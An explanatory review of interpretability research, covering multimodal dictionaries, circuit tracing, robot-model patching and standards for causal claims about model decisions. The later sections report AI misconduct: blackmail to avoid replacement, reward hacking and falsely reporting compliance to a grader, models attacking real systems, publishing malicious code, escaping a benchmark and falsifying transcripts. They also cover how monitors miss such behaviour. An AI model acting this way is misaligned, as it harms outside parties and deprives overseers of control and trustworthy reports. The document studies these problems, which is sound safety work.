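A researcher can instead train a new dictionary on activations from both images and text. Training works much as it does for text, but labelling the features is harder. Kravets and colleagues point out that a feature that fires on patches of dogs may represent dogs, one breed or something the dogs are doing. The usual method is to black out every patch that does not activate the feature and ask a vision-language model what the remaining fragments have in common. These fragments can be small or scattered, and may be unrecognisable without the background.

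Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found that this direct question produced a valid summary for only 66.4% of features at layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The share rose to 98.8% when they had a vision-language model describe each masked picture separately and a larger language model then look for what the descriptions had in common. These percentages measure how often each method produces a summary, not whether the summaries are right.

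In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) tried to restore some of the missing context. They studied the first 5,000 of the 131,072 entries in an SAE for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which uses the 24-by-24 grid described above. They gave the labelling model each masked picture together with its question and answer from the dataset. Two separate models then scored how well every label fitted each set of pictures. The correct label ranked first in 45–47% of cases, compared with 13–15% for an earlier method that used masked pictures alone.

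The true gain is probably smaller than the measured one. The new method produced far fewer image-based labels, so it may have left the hard features unlabelled, and each label was compared with fewer others, which made the test easier. The accompanying text could also give the labelling model a plausible subject that has little to do with the feature. The two methods did about equally well on a coarser test, which sorted the features into categories such as objects, textures and colours.

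### Scattered and split features

Image features also tend to be less coherent than text features. Liao and colleagues show a feature for a park bench that fires on the surrounding grass too. They measured monosemanticity, which is roughly how similar a feature's activating inputs are to each other. At layer 15, ordinary SAE features scored 0.869 on text and 0.492 on images.

An ordinary SAE treats every patch as an independent example, although neighbouring patches often belong to the same object. The structured SAE that Liao and colleagues introduced in July 2026 uses this information. It first groups the patches of each image into regions, based on how strongly they attend to each other and how close together they are. Two extra penalties then depend on *s*, the square root of the number of patches in a region on which a feature fires:

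exclusive penalty for a feature = (sum of *s* over all regions)²

group penalty for a region = sum of *s* over all features

If a feature fires on four patches in one region, *s* is 2 and the exclusive penalty is 4. If it fires on two patches in each of two regions, *s* is √2 in each and the penalty is (2√2)² = 8. The exclusive penalty therefore encourages each feature to fire in only one region. In a region with four patches, the group penalty is 2 if they all activate the same feature and 4 if each activates a different one, which encourages patches in the same region to share features.

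On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the structured SAE used fewer active entries than an ordinary one and still explained more than 99% of the variance. At layer 15, the overlap between features and regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the test regions come from the same grouping procedure as those in the penalties, so training directly rewarded a higher score. Comparing the features with regions outlined by people would be a fairer test.

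Liao and colleagues applied the penalties only to visual tokens, but the features also became more coherent on text, and the share with matching explanations for images and text rose by 4.3% at layer 5. This suggests that when a feature responds to a mixture of things in pictures, its meaning in text also becomes less clear.

Most dictionary features do not seem to combine text and images. Of the features that Lanza and colleagues could label, 2,291 represented something in text, 470 something in images, and 132 (under 5%) the same concept in both. They counted a feature as multimodal if its image-based and text-based labels had a similarity above 0.8. Of the 249 features with both kinds of label, 132 passed. With a threshold of 0.7, 223 would have passed, and with 0.9 only 23.

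The exact number of shared features therefore has little meaning. Even if all 249 counted as shared, they would make up less than a tenth of the labelled features. For example, a monitor that relied on a text-labelled feature for weapons could easily miss a picture of a weapon.

### Tracing an answer back to a picture

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traces how Gemma 3 4B processes images and text. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the model's 34 layers on a mixture of plain text, captioned images and visual questions. Training them took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The researchers also had to change the attribution graphs to allow influence in both directions between visual tokens.

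The transcoders trained on the mixture explained more of the variance than those trained only on text. But each kind was tested on its own type of data, so the comparison does not show how badly a text-only transcoder would do on images.

The researchers found features that combined visual and semantic information only from about layer 20 onward. Earlier features mostly belonged to one modality. This fits the late alignment in Gemma 2, but the finding rests on people's interpretation of features in one model.

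Some of the traced examples suggest that the model calculates partly with visual features. A picture of the sum 1 + 2 activated features in the middle layers for the visual appearance of a 3. A picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, although nothing in the prompt mentioned them. For a hand with six fingers, features for hands in general strongly activated those for "five" and outweighed the features that count what is in the picture, which would explain why the model miscounts.

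In one intervention, the prompt "This is the planet" was paired with a picture of Mars. The researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features for Earth, which they had found by tracing the same prompt with a picture of Earth. Later features and the answer changed to Earth.

These interventions were made in the replacement model. The Dallas experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku were a stricter test because they changed the original model. The Mars result shows that the circuit works as described in an approximate copy of Gemma, but the original could behave differently.

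Images also make the method slower. A graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one GPU, but finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took another 20 GPU-hours. The graphs contained many near-duplicate visual features. The researchers used maps of the encoder's attention to see which part of a picture a visual token corresponded to, but these maps sometimes missed the relevant region. A set of about 30 sea-otter pictures made the features in a sea-otter graph considerably easier to identify.

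### Concepts that text and images share

Text tools can sometimes work on images without realignment, as the text-trained dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet did. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* included an example in which the J-lens shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising an image of a face. Anthropic lists this among the model's internal assessments that appear nowhere in the text.

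The face is one of six chosen examples, so it shows that such a readout is possible but not how often it works. Only a picture supplied as pixels tests whether the lens works on information from visual tokens. Language models can also recognise faces drawn with keyboard characters or described in graphics code, but these consist of ordinary text tokens.

Huang and Wang provide more systematic evidence. They used 100 photographs, each with three target objects, and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about one object at a time without naming it. In the early layers of the language model, the lens rarely ranked the right object above the other two for all three questions, but it did so much more often in later layers. The increase was far smaller when a grey image replaced the photograph, so the wording of the questions explains only part of it.

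They also tested whether the model uses a concept it has taken from a picture. They showed it the Canadian flag, asked for that country's capital, and shifted the model's activations from Canada towards Australia. Swapping the directions for the two country names, as in the original J-lens experiments, left the answer at "Ottawa". The answer changed to "Canberra" when they swapped 25 word directions for each country, chosen to reconstruct together what was distinctive about that country's activations.

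Across pairs made from 50 flags, five such directions per country redirected nearly every answer about capitals, while about eight directions for spellings, translations and other forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half. This supports the idea that a concept taken from an image is spread over many words, so the model may still be using the concept even when swapping two names fails.

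But the broader swap may transfer more than the country. At every layer of the language model, it copies part of the activations from a run in which the model answered the same question about the Australian flag. In later layers, those activations may already contain the answer. Huang and Wang reduced this problem by excluding the names of capitals when choosing directions, but related directions could still carry some of the same information. A stricter test would take the Australian activations from a run with a different question, such as one about the flag's colours.

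### Testing dictionaries for vision

SAEs for vision encoders have the same evaluation problem as SAEs for text, and fewer established tests. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) compared the available measures on SAEs trained in 27 configurations, combining three SAE types, three image encoders and three sets of photographs.

Their own measure adapts a test of feature labels from work on language models. A program cuts each picture into a 4-by-4 grid, and a vision-language model describes every square. A language model reads the descriptions for five pictures that strongly activate a feature, together with the activation in each square, and proposes what the feature represents. It then uses this explanation to predict the activations for five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones. The score is the correlation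 between predicted and actual activations.

Reconstruction was good everywhere, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but the average label score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the descriptions reduced one configuration's score from 0.35 to about zero, so the method uses what is in the pictures. It is less clear how well the method matches human judgement. In a survey about two features, people's scores and the language model's had a correlation of 0.62 over 14 pictures (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

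The measures of quality mostly gave conflicting results. The label score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including the similarity-based monosemanticity score that others had proposed for the same purpose. A researcher could therefore make a vision SAE look good or bad by choosing which measure to report.

Chiaburu's group presents this as a challenge to the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers who train SAEs usually assume that there are many more directions than dimensions, that the directions are nearly perpendicular, and that only a few are active at once. The group argues that a dictionary can meet all three conditions even if people can't interpret any of its directions. It also found that sparser dictionaries had more overlapping directions, although under the hypothesis one would expect sparsity and nearly perpendicular directions to occur together.

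The first argument is sound, and it also applies to text. The second is weaker because the correlation mostly reflects differences between the three SAE types. The ReLU dictionaries had about half of their entries active at once and the TopK ones about a fifth, so neither was sparse in the usual sense. Only the third type, which adds entries one at a time, was sparse, with 0.8% active, and it had the highest label score in the study.

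Low scores can also come from vague descriptions of the squares or from a weak explaining model, as the group acknowledges. The study therefore shows that the usual measures cannot confirm the hypothesis for vision, but not that image encoders store concepts in some other way. A better test would use pictures in which people have marked the concepts.

### Sound and robot control

Models that take in sound are often built like those that take in images. An encoder turns short slices of a recording into vectors, and a projector passes them to the language model. A slice may contain only part of a spoken word, so text dictionaries and lenses would probably have similar trouble with it. But all the experiments described above used images, so they cannot show how serious the problem is for audio.

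The evidence for robots is more direct. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It usually adds a second network, the action expert, to a vision-language model. This network starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a short sequence of movements.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined two such models in October, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten household-style tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing a word with a more general one ("apple" with "fruit"), reversing a direction ("left" to "right"), naming an object that was not in the scene, or deleting the instruction.

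To find where the instruction mattered, they patched activations from a run with the correct instruction into a run with the altered one, one layer at a time, and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but much less to instructions that named an absent object. In GR00T, that change had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real object.

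If the models relied on the noun to decide what to pick up, naming an absent object should have disrupted them far more. They may instead identify the object from the scene. Both models had been further trained on these same ten tasks, and the layout of a scene may be enough to identify the task. Wulff and Cangelosi relate their results to earlier work by Grant, Zhao and Wang, who found that such further-trained models were effectively "vision-only". Even with an empty instruction, inserting the visual activations from a normal run restored nearly the same behaviour.

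But this does not show whether the models follow instructions, because Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the predicted movement with the original demonstration. If the instruction was changed to "right plate" and the model correctly reached to the right, the movement would count as an error. The study shows that wording influences the movement, and roughly where in the network it does so. Testing whether the models follow instructions would require running the robot, or a simulation of it, with instructions that call for different actions in the same scene.

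The study also shows a recipe failing to transfer between two models of the same general kind. Patching every layer separately takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead:

estimated effect = (correct activation − altered activation) · gradient of the error

These estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with actual patching for GR00T, but only 0.09 for π0.5. With reversed directions, the estimate for π0.5 had the wrong sign. The formula relies on the error changing in proportion to the activation, which apparently doesn't hold in π0.5, especially in early layers, where a change passes through many later steps. On a new robot model, a researcher should patch a few layers directly before trusting estimates for the rest.

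## Judging a claim about why a model made a decision

Auditors usually read a model's activations to explain something the model did. In one simple test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward may have driven the choice, but the model could also have treated the code as a hidden instruction, or the mention of even numbers could simply have made them more likely.

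### Five levels of claim

Explanations of a model's decision vary in how much they claim, and each stronger claim needs a further test. Shi and colleagues proposed six levels for judging whether a feature's label is justified. The five levels below apply similar reasoning to decisions.

| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Presence | The activations contain the information | A readout finds it in new examples and not where it should be missing |
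| 2. Influence | Changing the information changes the decision | Alter the activation and compare the decisions |
| 3. Specificity | The effect is larger than that of matched controls | Repeat with random directions of the same size and with related concepts |
| 4. Share | The information accounts for a stated part of the behaviour | Remove it across a defined set of cases and measure how much of the behaviour disappears |
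| 5. Prediction | The explanation holds in new cases | Write down what should happen, then run cases that played no part in forming the explanation |

In the odd-number experiment, NLA descriptions of the model's activations mentioned that even numbers earned a reward, which is evidence of presence. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the resulting difference to steer the model at a single token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often, so the information had influence. General disruption is unlikely to explain the change, because a random vector had less effect and the model always answered with a number. The edit also did not name the answer it was meant to produce. The claim that the model responds to the reward therefore reaches specificity, at least on this prompt. The researchers describe the behaviour as brittle, so it may not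 survive small changes of wording.

To state a share, a researcher can compare how often the behaviour occurs after removing the suspected cause (*r*) with how often it occurs after removing a random direction in the same way (*c*):

share = (*c* − *r*) ÷ *c*

If a model cheats on 20% of tasks after researchers remove a random direction and on 8% after they remove a "reward" direction, the reward direction's share of the cheating is (20 − 8) ÷ 20 = 60%. Shares for different causes don't have to add up to 100%. If the model cheats only when it represents both a reward and the absence of a checker, removing either one stops all the cheating, so each has a share of 100%. If either one is enough to produce the cheating, removing just one changes nothing, so each has a share of zero.

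Predictions from an internal explanation also need a comparison, because someone who has only read transcripts can often guess what a model will do next. They support the explanation when the transcripts alone would not have suggested them. NLA descriptions came close to this standard when they helped researchers find faulty training examples after Opus 4.6 had answered English prompts in Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" in one prompt with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, as one would expect if "vodka" was not the cause. Retraining without the faulty examples would test whether they caused the behaviour.

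### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Lindsey's group found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts writing a line of verse, rather than when it reaches the end of the line. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break between them. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku ended the second line with "habit". When they activated features for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green".

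This shows that the features influence the rhyme and gives some evidence that their effect is specific. A random disturbance might spoil the rhyme, but it would be very unlikely to produce "green". Still, activating features for a word might make that word more likely everywhere. A plan should also affect the words that lead up to the rhyme. For example, if the planned word were "owl", the model should write "an" before it rather than "a".

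The NLA experiment on Opus 4.6 repeated the finding with a different tool and a newer model. Editing the description from a rabbit to a mouse changed the rhyme about half the time. One of the new lines Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The adjective changed along with the animal, but either adjective would suit either animal, so this is weak evidence that the model planned the whole line.

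The success rate measures how often one particular edit worked, so it does not show that planning explains half of the model's rhymes. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may extend over several tokens, or may only partly survive reconstruction. Any of these would make the edit fail even if the model always planned its rhymes. The poem result on Opus 4.6 therefore shows only that the plan influences the rhyme. The odd-number result is stronger evidence because, in the poem test, the edited descriptions contained the very words that the model then wrote.

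The evidence from open-weight models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) measures implicit planning in several language models and finds planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku. But when Nanda's group tried Anthropic's J-lens poetry experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, they could not replicate it. Running both studies' methods on the same model and the same couplets would help show whether the results differed because of the model or the method.

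### Desperation and blackmail

Rhymes are convenient to study but matter little for safety. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) applied similar methods to blackmail and cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. The researchers averaged the activations over the stories, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each, and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

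vector for "desperate" = average over desperate stories − average over all emotions

They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. To check that the vectors responded to meaning and not just to particular words, they used prompts that differed only in a number, such as the dose of a painkiller someone had taken. The vectors' activity changed with the dose.

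The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. In its summary, Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

The first behavioural test measured the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read half of the activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of comparisons, and a deficit of 303 means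 winning about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's activation and the ratings was a good predictor of how adding that vector changed them (*r* = 0.85). This was a successful prediction about interventions, though it was tested on the same activities as the original correlations, and the added vectors were fairly large, at half the typical length of an activation.

The blackmail test used pushes one twentieth of that length. In the scenario, an AI email assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the reward-hacking test in the table, the model's task was to write code that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. It could either admit that no honest solution was fast enough or exploit a pattern in the test cases.

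| Behaviour | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Reward hacking on one task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across seven such coding tasks and a wider range of strengths, reward hacking rose from about 5% with the strongest push away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest push towards it.

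These large effects clearly show that steering influences the model's behaviour. The evidence that the effects are specific to particular emotions is good but incomplete. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so steering does not automatically increase it, and neither does negative emotion in general. But the blackmail and reward-hacking curves compare emotions only with each other, not with random directions of the same length, which would show how much any disturbance changes these rates.

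Steering away from "desperate" reduced blackmail from 22% to 0%, but this does not mean that desperation caused all of it. Steering pushes the activation towards the opposite of desperation, which goes further than removing what was there. To estimate the share of blackmail that desperation caused, the researchers would have to set the activity along the vector to its ordinary level and compare the result with a random removal.

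More natural evidence comes from six versions of the scenario, each run fifty times without steering. In the versions that led to more blackmail, "desperate" was also more active, even before the model began its reply. But six versions is a small sample, and the more threatening ones could have increased both this activation and blackmail without one causing the other.

Counting blackmail alone can also mislead. At high strengths, the "angry" vector reduced blackmail because the model announced the affair to the whole company and so had nothing left to threaten with. Steering most strongly away from "calm" often had the same result. The lower blackmail rate would look like an improvement, although the behaviour was arguably worse.

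Outsiders can't repeat the study on Sonnet 4.5 because the model is closed. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers related evidence. It looks for the components that produce emotional expression, using input texts that contain no emotion words, so differences in the activations should come from the emotion the model has to express rather than the wording. The study supports the general idea that models have identifiable mechanisms for emotion, but it does not test whether desperation leads to blackmail.

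### Suspicion of being tested

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail test on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone in this scenario. A model may behave well in a test because it has good dispositions or because it recognised the test. The results don't distinguish these explanations, which imply very different behaviour in use.

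Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers examined whether suspicion of being tested affected the model's behavior by suppressing its internal representations of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is evidence that those representations influenced its behavior, so developers cannot take the unmodified test results at face value, but it does not show how the model would behave in ordinary use. Suppressing a direction in the model's activations can also weaken caution or disrupt something else, so such an experiment needs to suppress random directions as a control. Only the change beyond what the random directions produce can be attributed to suspicion.

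Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later measured how often Opus 4.6 represents such suspicion without writing it down. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and generated an NLA description of each token. They then used a grading model to check whether each description referred to a test, and counted a transcript as suspicious if any of its 50 descriptions did.

Of 50 transcripts from the company's internal use of Claude Code, its programming assistant, 2 (4%) counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4% as the approximate background rate. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. For some programming tests, the descriptions named the benchmark.

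The rule that one description is enough has a strong effect on these rates. If each description had an independent chance *p* of a false alarm, the chance of wrongly marking a transcript would be

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per description would mark about 5% of transcripts, and a rate of 1% would mark about 39%. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. If the remaining 3% were false alarms and that rate were typical, about 78% of ordinary transcripts would count as suspicious. The low rate on Claude Code is therefore more reassuring than the agreement figure, but it is imprecise, since 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

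The method also misses suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model's replies expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The replies ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed the relevant sentence. Even for tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion, the descriptions often omitted it.

Researchers cannot check these readings against the model's real belief, because they know which texts came from tests but not whether the model represented them as tests. A model may recognise the format of a chemistry question without representing it as part of an evaluation. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is only more output, and the question itself may prompt the suspicion that it is being tested.

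The group therefore changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the readings followed:

- Test transcripts generally had higher readings than ordinary use.
- Steering towards a representation of being tested raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered them.
- Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged, though several of the differences were within the range of chance.

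These results support the claim that the concept is present in the model's activations. The steering check is the least informative about belief, because an NLA should detect a concept that researchers have just added to the activations. The realism check is more informative because it does not change the activations. None of the checks shows what a reading means in absolute terms. As the group points out, a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The readings can be used to compare two evaluations or two versions of a prompt.

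### The model's own written account

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations and often contains the explanation an auditor is looking for. But it can leave out the real cause or replace it with a better-sounding one. *What's the plan?* cites earlier work in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote reasoning that justified it. To do that, a model must represent the suggested answer before it writes the supposed reasons for it.

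In several of the experiments above, the model's output also failed to show what had influenced its behavior. Opus 4.6 did not mention the reward for even numbers. When the "desperate" vector made Sonnet 4.5 exploit the list-summing test, the transcript showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" was easier to spot because the transcript included text in capitals and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat.

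Internal evidence sometimes adds less than it seems to. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line saying it had not. NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though the model had written nothing about doing so. Anyone could have seen that the line was false by comparing the code with the instruction. The NLA added a possible motive, which nobody could confirm from the text.

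The gap may be widening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a reader can no longer assume that a difficult plan would have to appear in its chain of thought, though the model isn't necessarily hiding anything.

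Researchers can also stop a model and ask it what it is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA for detecting suspicion. When questioned, a model can reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn when it acted, and a deceptive model could lie. An NLA receives a single activation and is trained to describe it fully. This is a reasonable argument that NLAs carry a lower risk of deception, but they also invent details, and models seldom write their reasoning in a form that a second model needs to translate.

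### Investigating real incidents

The choice between these kinds of evidence became a practical matter in 2026, when several companies had to explain real harm. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The company said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation.

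Anthropic based this explanation on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as a simulation. In a fuller assessment later in the year, it withdrew the claim and acknowledged that it should not have said so much about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found a fourth incident, from January, which it has examined in less depth.

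The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Investigators tested the original explanation by replaying parts of the transcript with changes and by questioning the model at different points.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Show each piece of evidence separately to a fresh copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems; the original reasoning clearly did so for about 1% of actions |
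| Add hints that the internet was real just before a key decision | Statements that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued about 45% of the time with or without the hints |
| State outright that the target was on the live internet | The model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
| Remind the model which systems it was allowed to use | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder |
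| Describe a question about possible harm as private | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |

The hints are the most direct test of the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had continued only because it thought the internet was simulated, making it doubt this should have made it stop more often. The hints changed what it said but not what it did. The outright statement did stop it, so the distinction between real and simulated mattered somewhat. The model seems to have needed certainty before it would stop, and its own recent activity seems to have quickly outweighed a reminder.

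The first comparison is less clear than the two percentages make it look, because investigators asked the fresh copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself and did not do so for 27% of actions. But when the original model did take a position, it nearly always chose "simulated", so asking the copies directly cannot explain the whole difference.

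All of these tests changed what the model read rather than changing its activations directly. They show that several features of the situation influenced the model's decision, and the reminder test has a clear control because it includes a condition without the reminder. They don't identify the internal mechanism behind the decision.

The investigators used NLAs and the template lens, and treated agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that the activations contained a concept. The results "weakly suggested" that in some cases Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state, or expressed more confidence than it had. They also weakly suggested that an internal research model involved in another incident had rationalised the evidence to continue its task. The investigators found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

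These internal findings are only weak evidence that the concept was present in the model. Agreement between two tools makes an error by one of them less likely, but it does not show that the concept affected the decision. Anthropic trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Anthropic's first explanation had failed because it relied too much on written reasoning, but the later one improved mainly because researchers tested that reasoning against edited transcripts and repeated questions, with internal readings as supporting evidence.

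The investigators also looked for a cause in training. They found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, and they could not identify a single root cause. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is evidence that the remedy helps, but it does not establish what caused the biased reasoning, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

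In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the repeat cannot show what they would do on the real internet.

The same problem arises in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mythos 5, which had deliberately been given internet access, took unauthorised actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause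 was improved training or awareness of being tested. Suppressing that awareness in the newer models, with random directions as a control, would provide evidence that behaviour alone cannot.

Investigators cannot always query the model they are investigating. In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators, METR and the research group Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

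The agents had also tried to alter the record. Henry reports that METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better attempts that it had missed. This is a strong reason to keep activations, or at least a working copy of the model and the exact inputs needed to recompute them. Reading transcripts can still help. OpenAI said that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running.

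### Production monitors and Anthropic's change of aim

An investigation can take weeks, but a monitor has to assess a model's behaviour as it happens and at a much larger scale. Anthropic looked for further incidents by searching about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then having Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. NLAs are far too slow for that many transcripts.

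Text monitors are fast enough, but they depend on text that can be misleading. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event. They missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads activations would not have to rely on the model's written argument, but it could still be misled if the activations contained the same biased conclusion.

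On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described how Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities in response to such problems. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on text readouts, though the team does not yet consider the readouts reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The team will focus on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

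This change makes sense because monitors that read only text will miss more if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, and companies need alternatives before that happens. A monitor can also be useful if it only detects that something is present, without explaining everything, provided that its error rates are known and someone follows up its warnings. Complete explanation looks remote, since Turner's group could not reach a simple description of even a tiny one-layer model. Google DeepMind's team had moved in the same direction a year earlier.

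The main objection to text readouts is that they give the weakest evidence in the highest-stakes cases. They can suggest that a model suspected a test or doubted its own statements, but in the incident investigation they gave only weak evidence that such concepts were present. Researchers need interventions with controls to show that a concept caused a decision. They need some account of the mechanism to say how much of the behaviour the concept explains or when it will matter again. If researchers put most of their effort into better readouts, auditors may get more hypotheses than they can check.

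False alarms are another concern. The 4% background rate in the suspicion study would produce 40,000 warnings in a million ordinary transcripts. A production monitor would have different settings and targets, so its rate could be far lower, but serious incidents are so rare that false alarms could still far outnumber real detections. This is a good reason to use such monitors to select transcripts for closer examination and rely on other safeguards for blocking.

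The time horizon of 6 to 18 months also favours methods that already work over ideas that need more time. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's admission that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents with long chains of thought. This could be a reason to build practical tools for these cases, or a sign that the field still lacks the basic understanding such tools require.

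The change seems justified for monitoring, where a measurable improvement is valuable even without a full explanation. It is riskier for investigations, because after an incident a company has to explain why its model acted as it did, and Anthropic's withdrawn explanation from July shows how convincing a wrong answer can be. The basic research the team has kept is therefore important, as are tests in which researchers plant a known cause in a model and measure how often an investigator using these tools identifies it.
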